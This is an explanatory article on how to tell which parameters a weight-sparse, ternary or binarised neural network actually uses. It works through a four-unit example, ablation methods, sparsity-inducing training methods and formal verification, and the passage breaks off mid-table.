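# Verifying which parameters a sparse or quantised neural network actually uses

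## What it means for a network to use a parameter

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in repeated small steps until the function does well on example data. Large language models have billions of parameters, and in an ordinary (dense) network nearly all of them are nonzero after training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a network's parameters and intermediate results to work out what procedure the network carries out. This is hard partly because a single parameter may contribute to many unrelated computations.

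Some training methods produce weight-sparse networks, in which most parameters are exactly zero. Others use quantisation, which limits parameters, and sometimes intermediate results, to a small set of values. In a binarised network there are only two, usually +1 and −1. Engineers adopted both approaches mainly to save memory and computation. Some researchers now hope that they will also let an outsider who has the network's file, but took no part in the training, determine which parameters the network relies on. However, "relies on" and "uses" have several meanings in this literature, and a method that identifies the parameters used in one sense may not identify those used in another.

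### Units, layers and a small example

The simplest networks consist of units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The weights and biases are parameters, which stay fixed after training, whereas activations depend on the input and exist only while the network is running.

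Four hidden units are enough to show most of the difficulties. Take a network whose input x is a number between 0 and 1:

h1 = h2 = h4 = ReLU(x)

h3 = ReLU(x − 2)

y = h1 + h2 − h4 + 5·h3

Its file has 13 entries: four weights into the hidden units (all 1), four hidden biases (−2 for h3, zero for the rest), four weights out (5 for h3, and 1, 1 and −1 for the others) and an output bias of zero. L0, the number of non-zero parameters, is 9. On the permitted inputs, h1, h2 and h4 all equal x. Unit h3 is always zero, because x − 2 lies between −2 and −1 and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The output is therefore x + x − x + 0, which equals the input x.

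Most language models use a larger design, the transformer, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each entry in the list is a channel. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which are banks of hidden units much like the four above, work on each position separately. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so a change in one layer's output can affect all later layers.

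*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) treats a transformer as a graph. A node is a single hidden unit, an attention channel, or one read or write of a residual channel, and an edge is a non-zero entry in a weight matrix. By this definition, h1, its read of x and its write to y make up three nodes and two edges. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

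### Removing parts

Researchers find out what depends on a part of a network by ablating it, which means replacing its value and running the network again. Zero ablation replaces the value with 0, which for a weight removes the connection. Mean ablation replaces the value with its average over a reference set of inputs, and researchers generally use it on activations. If the inputs to the four-unit network are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 for h1, h2 and h4, and 0 for h3.

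| Units removed | Output, zero ablation | Output, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| none | x | x |
| h3 | x | x |
| h1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h4 | 2x | 2x − 0.5 |
| h2 and h4 | x | x |
| all except h1 | x | x |
| all except h2 | x | x |

Here the same removals are harmless under both methods, but the harmful ones do different amounts of damage. Removing h1 gives a mean squared error of 1/3 under zero ablation and 1/12 under mean ablation.

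Neither substitute is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect an activation to rest at zero, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers do not generally regard zero ablation as principled unless a unit's default value is 0. If a transformer layer suddenly adds nothing to the residual stream, later layers may receive inputs unlike any they saw in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both substitutes and found that zero ablation required more components in the final submodel to maintain performance.

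Mean ablation has a different weakness. It fixes a part at one value, so a proposed explanation may pass this test but fail when the part takes other values it normally has. Gao and colleagues, who use mean ablation, acknowledge this. In early trials, they found it much harder to meet a stricter condition, which requires the explanation to hold when a supposedly irrelevant node takes any value it took on the training data.

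A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which parts to keep. The four units allow 16 masks, and six of them reproduce y = x exactly: h1 alone, h2 alone, or h1, h2 and h4 together, each with or without h3. A real model has too many masks to try them all, so Gao and colleagues attach an adjustable number to each node, keep the node when its number is positive, and tune all the numbers to minimise a weighted sum of the task error and the count of nodes kept.

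The parts that a mask keeps may form a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose components are hypothesised to drive its behaviour on a task. If the circuit reproduces the output on stated inputs with everything else removed, it is a sufficient set for those inputs. Faithfulness also requires the circuit to reach its result in the same way as the full network. Unit h1 alone gives the right answer by copying x once, whereas the full network adds two copies and subtracts a third. Whether that difference matters depends on what the outsider wants to know.

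*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the two standard tests. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. Gao and colleagues apply both tests to their circuits. In the small network, h1 passes both, because y is zero without it and equals x when only h1 is active. The same is true of h2. Although h2 can produce x alone, it cannot replace h1 while h4 is active, because h2 and h4 cancel. A circuit can therefore be both necessary and sufficient while another circuit passes the same tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly points out that researchers often call a set of components *the* mechanism without ruling out other pathways, even though a claim of uniqueness requires doing so.

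A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. A probe on h4 would recover x perfectly even if the weight from h4 to the output were zero. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the output depends on it.

### Four senses of "used"

In the weakest sense, a network uses a parameter if its value in the file is non-zero. Anyone can check this without running the network by counting the non-zero parameters, and the example has nine. The count doesn't show how much each one matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, zeroed non-zero weights one at a time in four language models, two sparse and two dense, and measured the change in average prediction error (cross-entropy). The effects ranged from above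 10⁻³ to below 10⁻⁶ in all four models, and the smallest were too small to distinguish from measurement noise.

Under a stricter definition, a network uses a parameter only if that parameter can change the output on some possible input. The count then depends on which inputs are possible. If x can be any real number, all nine parameters count as used. At x = 3, for example, h3 equals 1 and the output is 8, whereas the other units alone would give 3. If x is limited to values from 0 to 1, the two weights of h3 cannot change the output, so only seven parameters count.

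The bias of h3 stays on the list because setting it from −2 to zero turns h3 into another copy of x and changes the output to 6x. With the bias in place, h3 outputs zero on these inputs, so removing the whole unit does not change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a silent ReLU unit as an example of how parameters can have no downstream effect on an input. The example holds when all the unit's parameters are removed together, but can fail when only one is removed. The term *used parameter* is best kept for a parameter whose removal, on its own, changes the output for some input in a stated set. By that definition, the network has seven used parameters on the interval from 0 to 1.

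"Used" can also mean needed on one given input. In this sense, the network uses the same seven parameters at x = 0.5 but none at x = 0, where every activation is zero and removing any single parameter leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues' method assumes that a typical network does not use all of its parts on every input, or at least not to the same degree. They count a part as unneeded on an input only if an experimenter can remove it, wholly or partly and in any combination with the other unneeded parts, without changing the output on that input. Removing units h2 and h4 together leaves y = x, so a rule that tested only joint removal could count both as unneeded. The stricter rule counts both as needed because removing either one alone changes y.

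Finally, a parameter may be needed for a given task. A task covers only part of what the network does, and researchers usually judge success by an average score with some tolerance. Suppose the task is to tell whether x is above zero, and the rule is to answer yes when y is positive. Without h4, the output is 2x and every answer is still right, so h4 is not needed. Without h1 or without h2, the output is always zero, so the answer is always no. Only the four weights of h1 and h2 are needed for this task. Gao and colleagues use similar tasks: 20 simple choices between two continuations of Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they prune the network to the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed level of error. A weight outside that circuit may still be essential for other tasks.

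| Sense of "used" | Inputs considered | Parameters that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero in the file | none | 9 |
| Able to change the output | all real numbers | 9 |
| Able to change the output | 0 to 1 | 7 |
| Needed on a given input | x = 0.5 | 7 |
| Needed on a given input | x = 0 | 0 |
| Needed to tell whether x is above zero | 0 to 1 | 4 |

All these counts come from removing one parameter at a time, which can also miss parts that matter. Suppose h4 is permanently deleted, so the output is 2x, and the task is still to tell whether x is above zero. Removing either h1 or h2 leaves x, which still gives the right answers, so one-at-a-time testing finds neither unit necessary, even though the network fails when both are removed. Mueller calls this overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce an effect, so removing them one at a time systematically misses them all.

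Trained models also show this kind of redundancy. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected neurons in BERT, an older language model, that are enough for a probe to recognise machine-written text. When the experimenters replaced the values of those neurons with their averages, a probe that used all 9,216 neurons could largely compensate by using the others. Because the experiment tested only what the probe needed, it doesn't show which neurons BERT itself needs.

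In mixture-of-experts models, the "active parameters" are the weights that the model invokes for one token, a meaning that matches none of the four senses. These models contain many parallel blocks called experts and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that because the router chooses separately for each token, a batch of text can use every expert even if each token uses only two. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) explicitly distinguishes active parameters from non-zero activations and from all the weights that a batch invokes.

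A network can compute with a weight that has no effect on its output. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a model with 1.01 billion parameters, 302 million of them active. The active count includes two experts per layer, even when the model multiplies one expert's output by zero. Gao and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense rather than weight-sparse, because almost all of their weights are non-zero.

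### Identifiable, inspectable, guaranteed

Suppose an outsider has the file of the four-unit network and wants to name the part responsible for y = x on the interval from 0 to 1. If the criterion is the smallest sufficient set of units, h1 and h2 each qualify, and the evidence gives no reason to choose one over the other. The responsible part is then not identifiable. A part is identifiable if the stated evidence determines it uniquely, ignoring differences that the outsider has declared not to matter. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term from statistics and applied it to explanations of networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks so small that they could enumerate every candidate circuit, and found several that reproduced the same behaviour without error.

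The outsider can recover a unique answer here in two ways. One is to treat h1 and h2 as interchangeable, which is reasonable because their weights are identical. The other is to change the criterion. Once the inputs and the meaning of removal are fixed, the list of used parameters is unique and has seven entries. The strict rule of Bushnaq and colleagues, applied to whole units at x = 0.5, also gives one answer: h1, h2 and h4. Both lists include a pair that cancels, which a shorter explanation could leave out. Identifiability therefore depends on both the criterion and the network, and claims about it mean little unless they state the criterion.

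A unique list may still be unreadable. An exact list of a million used parameters would be identified but would not, by itself, help a reader. A network is inspectable if a person can understand a description of it that also predicts its behaviour on fresh inputs. The small network meets this standard because it can be described as "three copies of x, of which two cancel, and a unit that switches on above 2", which is short and, together with the weights, correctly gives y = 8 at x = 3. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test whether single weights are inspectable. A language model writes a short rule for where in a text a given weight matters, and the rule counts only if it also works on text that was not used to write it. Gao and colleagues instead measure circuit size, and concede that compactness is only a proxy for human understanding.

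Testing a thousand values of x between 0 and 1 will show h3 inactive every time, but this is good evidence only about those values. A proof that x − 2 is negative for every x up to 1 covers the whole interval, though it does not extend to x = 3. A machine-checked proof of this kind is called a certificate. Hadad and colleagues apply the same distinction to circuits. A circuit may match the full network at every tested point and fail after a small change to the input, so they use verification software to establish that the two agree, within a stated tolerance, across a continuous region. Under one of their formal definitions, h1, h2 and h4 would form a minimal circuit, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit, even though removing a pair does not.

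Testing a sample of inputs can prove that a parameter is used, since one input on which the output changes is enough, but it cannot prove that a parameter is unused. An outsider can confirm from the file alone that parameters stored as zero are unused, because replacing zero with zero never changes the output. Every used parameter is therefore non-zero, but some non-zero parameters may be unused, as two are in the small network on its permitted inputs. In a trained model, the number of unused non-zero parameters depends first of all on how the training method sets weights to zero.

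## Training methods that set weights exactly to zero

Ordinary training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. Each update shifts every weight by a small amount, and a weight is no more likely to stop at zero than at 0.0013 or −0.02. Researchers who want zeros therefore have to change the training procedure. They can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, or overwrite weights after each update. The method affects how many zeros there are and where they fall, but a zero in the file has the same meaning whichever method produced it.

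### Penalising the size of weights

L1 regularisation adds to the training error a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Take a single weight w with error ½(w − a)², so that a is the value the data favour. Training then minimises ½(w − a)² + λ|w|. To the right of zero the slope of this sum is w − a + λ, which vanishes at w = a − λ. That point is to the right of zero only if a is greater than λ. The same argument applies on the left, and if a lies between −λ and λ, the lowest point is zero itself. Statisticians call the resulting formula soft thresholding:

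w* = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

With λ = 0.5, a = 2 gives 1.5 and a = 0.3 gives exactly 0.

Plain gradient descent does not settle on that zero. The penalty's slope is +0.5 just above zero and −0.5 just below, so it doesn't shrink as the weight approaches zero, and a fixed step size makes the weight overshoot. With a = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, a weight at 0.02 moves to −0.002, then to 0.078, 0.050, 0.025, 0.003 and −0.017, and it keeps crossing zero in this way. A smaller step size makes these swings smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

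A proximal step first moves the weight using only the slope of the error, then applies the soft-threshold formula with a threshold equal to λ times the step size (0.05 in this example). Starting from 0.02, the first part gives 0.048, which is below the threshold, so the second part returns 0. On the next update the first part gives 0.03, the second part returns 0 again, and the weight stays at 0.

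An outsider checking the network cannot treat a weight of 0.003 as zero without choosing a cut-off and defending it. A thousand such weights feeding one neuron, each receiving an input of 1, contribute a total of 3. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in attention layers, where naive regularisation leaves small positive values that still let information through.

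Even when L1 regularisation sets some weights exactly to zero, it shrinks the others. In the example, a weight that would have been 2 without the penalty ended at 1.5.

### Penalising the number of weights

L0 regularisation charges a fixed price for each non-zero weight, whatever its size. In the one-weight example the best value is then either a or zero, and the weight at 2 stays at 2. But the count doesn't change when a weight moves slightly, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and a network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible patterns of zeros. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this by multiplying each weight by a random gate z between 0 and 1. During training, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes the gate as follows:

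s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), squeezes any number t into the range between 0 and 1 but never reaches either end. The second line stretches that range to run from γ to ζ, which Louizos and colleagues set to −0.1 and 1.1. The third line clips the stretched value to between 0 and 1, so any value below zero gives a gate of exactly zero. They call the resulting distribution "hard concrete". Training adjusts log α, which makes the gate more or less likely to open, while β, fixed at 2/3, controls how strongly the draws cluster near the two ends.

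The chance that a gate is not zero has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ))

With these constants, the probability that a gate is non-zero equals sigmoid(log α + 1.60). The sum of these probabilities over all the gates is the expected L0, and training minimises the error plus λ times this sum. Unlike the count of non-zero gates, the sum changes smoothly with log α, so gradient descent can reduce it. After training, the gate no longer uses a random number and is set to min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)). The final weight is the trained weight multiplied by this gate.

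| | log α = 0 | log α = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the gate is non-zero in training | 83% | 8% |
| Value after stretching, without noise | 0.5 | −0.078 |
| Gate at test time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Final weight, if the trained weight is 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The expected L0 therefore differs from the L0 of the finished network. At test time, a gate closes when log α falls to −2.40, but at that value 31% of the draws in training are still non-zero. A thousand gates at log α = −4 add about 83 to the expected count and nothing to the final count. An outsider should count zeros in the finished weights and ignore the penalty the developer reports from training.

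Louizos and colleagues ran all their experiments with one gate per unit or per group of weights, because removing whole units saves more computation. On a standard handwritten-digit test, a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units shrank to 219 inputs and layers of 214 and 100, with an error rate of 1.4%. The zeros in such a network come in blocks, and the individual weights within a surviving unit have no gates of their own.

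Gao and colleagues found that hard concrete gates gave slightly higher loss than their own method at every level of sparsity on a small language-modelling task. With a strong penalty, the gated model often set all its weights to zero and stopped learning, so they had to set a minimum value for the penalty. They say their result agrees with *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which compared such techniques on machine translation.

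### The straight-through estimator

A simpler gate, with no randomness, equals 1 when an adjustable number τ is positive and 0 otherwise. It produces exact zeros immediately, but its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent cannot adjust τ.

The straight-through estimator, which both Louizos and colleagues and Gao and colleagues trace to Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), avoids this problem by using the real step to compute the network's output but treating its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. Suppose an open gate lets through a value of 2 where the right output is 0, and the error is half the squared output. The error then changes at a rate of 4 with the gate's value. Because the step's true slope is 0, the true gradient for τ is 4 × 0 = 0, whereas the straight-through gradient is 4 × 1 = 4. With τ at 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, the update moves τ to 0.1 −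 0.05 × 4 = −0.1, and the gate closes.

This gradient isn't the slope of the network's actual error, and Louizos and colleagues reject the method for gates because it is biased. The bias can lead training to close the wrong gates, but a closed gate is still exactly zero. Training quantised networks raises the same difficulty, because rounding a weight to a few permitted values also involves a step function. Gao and colleagues use a variant, with the slope of a sigmoid in place of 1, to tune the masks that pick out a circuit in a finished model. They don't need it to train the sparse weights.

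### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues instead overwrite weights directly. One step of their training runs as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient of the prediction error for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. AdamW, a common optimiser that scales each weight's update using running averages of its past gradients, updates all of them.
3. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

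For example, a matrix may have four entries and a limit of two nonzero weights. If an update leaves 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the program stores 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. If the next update changes these to 0.85, −0.3, 0.35 and 0.01, the program zeroes the second weight and keeps the third. A zeroed weight can therefore return, but it must grow large enough in a single update, because otherwise the program resets it to zero. Gao and colleagues believe their method doesn't explore different masks as efficiently as it could.

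Gao and colleagues start training with a dense network. Over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models), they linearly lower the number of non-zero weights allowed until it reaches the target, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They call this annealing. They also increase the size of the updates as the number falls, and found that annealing did not help without this change.

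With L1 or gates, the experimenter sets the strength of the penalty on weights, and the number that stay nonzero depends on the data. With the top-k method, the experimenter sets that number directly, so a final count of one in a thousand does not show how many weights the task needs. The experimenter also decides before training that every matrix will keep the same fraction of its weights.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable capability. Hardware is part of the reason. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 989 trillion half-precision operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in its other units. Zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix generally prevent a program from using the faster units. The gradients and the optimiser's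 running averages also stay dense throughout training, so most of the zeros save no memory at that stage.

Training also leaves many dead neurons, hidden units that contribute nothing but use up some of the allowed non-zero weights. To reduce their number, the program keeps at least four non-zero weights in each unit or attention channel. Gao and colleagues report that this rule makes the loss worse, and they are not sure they would use it again. They do not expect sparse networks ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and they have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping them interpretable.

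### Removing attention links from existing models

Draye and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a trained dense model and removing attention edges instead of weights. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which calculates how much information every token position takes from each earlier position. An attention edge is a link between two positions in one head. The head uses the text to compute two lists of numbers at each position, called the query and the key, which determine the strength of each edge.

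The method gives each edge a gate that is either 0 or 1, and opens it with probability sigmoid(q·k), where q and k are the query and key. Further training then minimises the expected number of open edges while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen target. A multiplier enforces this limit. It falls while the loss is under the target, which increases the pressure to remove edges, and rises when the loss exceeds the target, so that accuracy takes priority.

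| Model | Loss before | Target | Loss after | Attention edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Both losses rose slightly, up to the tolerance the experimenters had allowed, though the abstract describes this as retaining the original loss. The sparse OLMo scored about as well as the original on a range of benchmarks.

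The sparse OLMo has 7 billion parameters, far more than any network that Gao and colleagues trained, but its weight matrices remain dense, so the two results are not comparable as evidence about which parameters a network uses. A closed edge passes nothing between two positions while the model processes a particular text, but another text can open the corresponding edge. Inspecting the model file therefore cannot rule out the use of any weight. The method does reduce the number of routes between tokens to examine on each text, and Draye and colleagues find that circuits for specific tasks shrink accordingly.

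### What an exact zero guarantees

A zero weight contributes nothing on any input, so the number of non-zero weights is an upper bound on the number the network uses. This bound holds for networks of any size and for inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the account of the training is honest. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters with the top-k method. In those with 90% of their weights at zero, at most 10% of the weights can be used.

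The bound covers only the parts of a network that the method makes sparse. Gao and colleagues add to their models one dense table with an entry for every pair of tokens, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which token tends to follow which. Their vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, and the training method forces none of them to zero.

A nonzero weight may still be unused, so the number of nonzero weights is only an upper bound on the number the network uses. The simplest case is a weight leading into a hidden unit that has no outgoing weights. *On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes how to find such weights. An outsider deletes every hidden unit with no outgoing weights, then every unit that fed only those, and so on back towards the input. A hidden unit with no incoming weights can also be deleted,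 unless it has a bias, because it may then still send a constant forward. The remaining weights lie on some path from input to output. This check needs only the model file, and it lowers the upper bound for all inputs.

*Connectivity Matters* (2021) measured how disconnected weights affect compression. They may be negligible at compression rates of up to 10 or 100 times, but they become common in sparser networks. In a small image classifier with randomly deleted weights, the true compression could be orders of magnitude higher than the rate calculated by counting zeros. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues keep one weight in a thousand, a compression rate of 1,000 times, which is beyond the range where the effect is negligible. However, their method does not delete weights at random, and its minimum of four weights per unit may prevent some of the disconnection.

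Gao and colleagues suspect that the same minimum also artificially keeps some irrelevant neurons in the network. These neurons have non-zero weights, and if those weights are connected to the output, tracing paths will not remove them. To show that the weights are unused, an outsider would need a proof over a stated range of inputs, as for the silent unit h3.

These methods also don't guarantee that the surviving set of weights is the smallest that would suffice. Louizos and colleagues minimise a smooth substitute for L0 because searching through all the patterns is intractable. The top-k method ranks weights by size, but a small weight can matter a great deal if the activation it multiplies is large. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, top-k produced better networks than the gates at every level of sparsity, so better solutions of the same size evidently existed than those the gates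 produced, though nothing shows that top-k's were the best possible.

### Whether a second training run keeps the same weights

A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the training data. If two different seeds produced the same mask, that would suggest the mask depends more on the task than on the randomness of one run.

Comparing the masks from two runs weight by weight can mislead, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the entries in the file without changing the function. If one run keeps only a path through h1 and another keeps only an identical path through h2, their masks have no weights in common even though the two networks compute the same function. A fair comparison therefore requires matching the hidden units before comparing the masks.

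Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, tested how much it helps to match the units of two networks before reusing a mask. They took a mask from one trained image classifier and used it to train a second network from different random weights, which worked poorly. They then trained a dense version of the second network, paired its units with those of the first by comparing activations, and rearranged the mask to fit. Accuracy rose at every width they tried, and the advantage grew with sparsity, up to the 97% maximum they tested. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) had also found that masks transfer better after matching. Some of the information in a mask is therefore common to different runs. But both experiments show only that a mask from one run can work in another, and a second run might still produce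 a different mask if it were trained without the borrowed one.

The weights that pruning keeps appear to depend partly on the training data. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) pruned image classifiers that started from identical weights but were trained on different examples, chosen by six different rules. Their masks, which record the weights kept, were identical while the training data were the same and diverged sharply once the data differed. At 95% sparsity, two random masks would have a Jaccard similarity (the number of weights that both keep, divided by the number that either keeps) of about 0.026. The final masks had a similarity of roughly ten times that, so two masks shared about two-fifths of the weights that each kept. The remaining differences are unlikely to be the same units in a different order, because the networks had the same starting point. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning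 masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) reports that reshuffling the training data changes which weights standard pruning removes, and suggests that there may therefore be no single best sparse structure.

These experiments used pruned classifiers, not sparse language models. Sheng and Fu trained sparse transformers with three seeds at each level of sparsity, but they compared circuits extracted from the models, and the overlap between circuits also depends on how the experimenter extracts and ranks them. There is therefore only indirect evidence on whether two top-k language models would keep the same weights after their units were matched, and it suggests partial agreement at best.

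The upper bound on what a network can use holds for each file separately, so an outsider with one file can rely on it without checking that two training runs agree. Agreement matters for the stronger claim that the task itself requires the structure found in the surviving weights. Better optimisation may not be enough to establish that claim, since a task may have more than one smallest possible network.

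## Rounding weights to a few values, and what can then be proved

Quantisation can also leave exact zeros in a network's file. In the uniform version, which *A Survey on Methods and Theories of Quantized Neural Networks* (2018) describes, a program moves each number to the nearest of several equally spaced values. If the spacing, or step, is s, a weight w becomes:

q(w) = s · round(w / s)

Rounding weights to the nearest multiple of 0.1 turns a weight of 0.04 into 0. Twenty such weights, each receiving an input of 1, add 0.8 to a neuron's sum before rounding and nothing afterwards. Rounding can also enlarge small weights. Twenty weights of 0.06 become 0.1 each, so with the same inputs their total contribution rises from 1.2 to 2.

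Counting the non-zero weights therefore gives an upper bound on how many weights the rounded network uses, but not on how many the original uses, because the original's twenty small weights may together matter a great deal. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so checks should be done on the version people will run.

Rounding a neuron's weights sometimes leaves its output unchanged for every input. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. Rounding each number to the nearest whole number gives A + B − C ≥ 1, which agrees with the original on all eight possible inputs. The rounded neuron is also easier to describe. It outputs 1 when C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or when all three are 1. Restricting a network's weights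 to a few values can therefore turn its arithmetic into logic, which software can check for every input at once.

### Three permitted values or two

BitNet b1.58, a language-model design that *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced, restricts the weights in a transformer's linear layers to −1, 0 and 1. The name refers to the information in a choice among three values, about 1.58 bits. For each weight matrix, the program calculates γ, the average of the weights' absolute values, and applies this rule:

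t(w) = max(−1, min(1, round(w / (γ + ε))))

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. For the weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.5, γ is 0.5.

| Weight | Divided by 0.5 | Rounded | Limited to −1, 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the version that *BitNet Distillation* (2025) uses, the program then multiplies the results by γ, so the layer computes with 0.5, 0, 0.5 and −0.5. The weights 0.9 and 0.4 have both become 0.5.

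A weight becomes zero when its absolute value is less than half the average absolute value in its matrix, so the outcome depends on the other weights. In a matrix containing 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1, that average is 0.2, so the weight of −0.2 becomes −1. This rule does not fix the number of zeros in advance, unlike the method of Gao and colleagues, which keeps only a chosen number of the largest weights.

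During training, the program keeps a more precise 16-bit copy of each weight, called a shadow weight. It computes the output with the ternary values and updates the shadow weights with the straight-through estimator. *When are 1.58 bits enough?* (2024) explains that developers can discard the shadow weights after training, because the network has only computed its outputs with the ternary ones. An outsider who receives the final file therefore doesn't have to choose a cut-off below which a weight counts as zero.

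A ternary weight of 0 marks a connection as absent. Binarised weights cannot do this because they are all either +1 or −1. In a binarised network, L0 is therefore the total number of weights in the design, and does not show which ones matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) based its models on BitNet, the binarised predecessor of BitNet b1.58. In the literature on verification, some networks called "binarised" also allow weights of zero.

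### A non-zero weight that does nothing

Even when all the weights are small whole numbers, a non-zero weight may be unused. For example, if a neuron has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when 3a + b is at least 2, then b never affects the output.

| a | b | 3a + b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The output always equals a. The weight on b is 1, so it adds to L0, but setting it to zero doesn't change the output. This depends on the threshold, which is 2. If the sum had to reach 1, the neuron would compute "a or b", and if it had to reach 4, it would compute "a and b". Both weights would be used in either case. The result also depends on the permitted inputs, because b alone could reach the threshold if it were allowed to take the value 2.

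The example needs weights of unequal size. If a neuron's weights and inputs are all +1 or −1, it in effect counts the inputs that match their weights in sign and switches on when the count reaches some number k. Unless its output is constant, some input patterns have exactly k matches, and flipping any one of those k inputs switches the neuron off. Any input can be among the k, so the output depends on all of them. If a weight were set to zero, the neuron would give the same output before and after its input was flipped, and one of those outputs would be wrong. Every weight is therefore used, as long as every input pattern can occur. In a deeper layer, checking one neuron at a time is not enough, because the earlier neurons may be unable to produce some patterns and a later layer may ignore the neuron's output.

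### Turning the question into a query

Let F be the whole network and F′ a copy with one weight set to zero. The weight is used if some permitted input x gives F(x) ≠ F′(x). If a solver finds such an input, anyone can confirm the result by running both versions on it. If the solver proves that no such input exists, this certifies that the weight is unused on the permitted inputs.

Whether a weight is used depends on what counts as the output. A weight may change a classifier's scores for each category without ever changing which category scores highest. Such a weight is used if the output is the list of scores, but not if the output is only the label.

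Testing every weight separately in a network with n non-zero weights takes n of these queries. Testing whether one particular group of weights can be removed together takes one more query, but there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. With 20 weights, that is 20 queries for the single weights and 1,048,575 for all the groups. The results for single weights do not determine the results for larger groups because of overdetermination, in which removing either of two weights alone may leave the output unchanged even though removing both changes it.

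A faster procedure deletes any weight that passes the test, then tests the remaining weights against the original network, and repeats until no other weight can be deleted on its own. This takes at most n(n + 1)/2 queries. The remaining weights form a sufficient set, but not necessarily the smallest one, and testing the weights in a different order may leave a different set.

### From neurons to a Boolean formula

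In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) work through an example neuron with four inputs and a bias. They treat the bias as the weight on a fifth input that is always +1.

| | Bias | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weight | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Product | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

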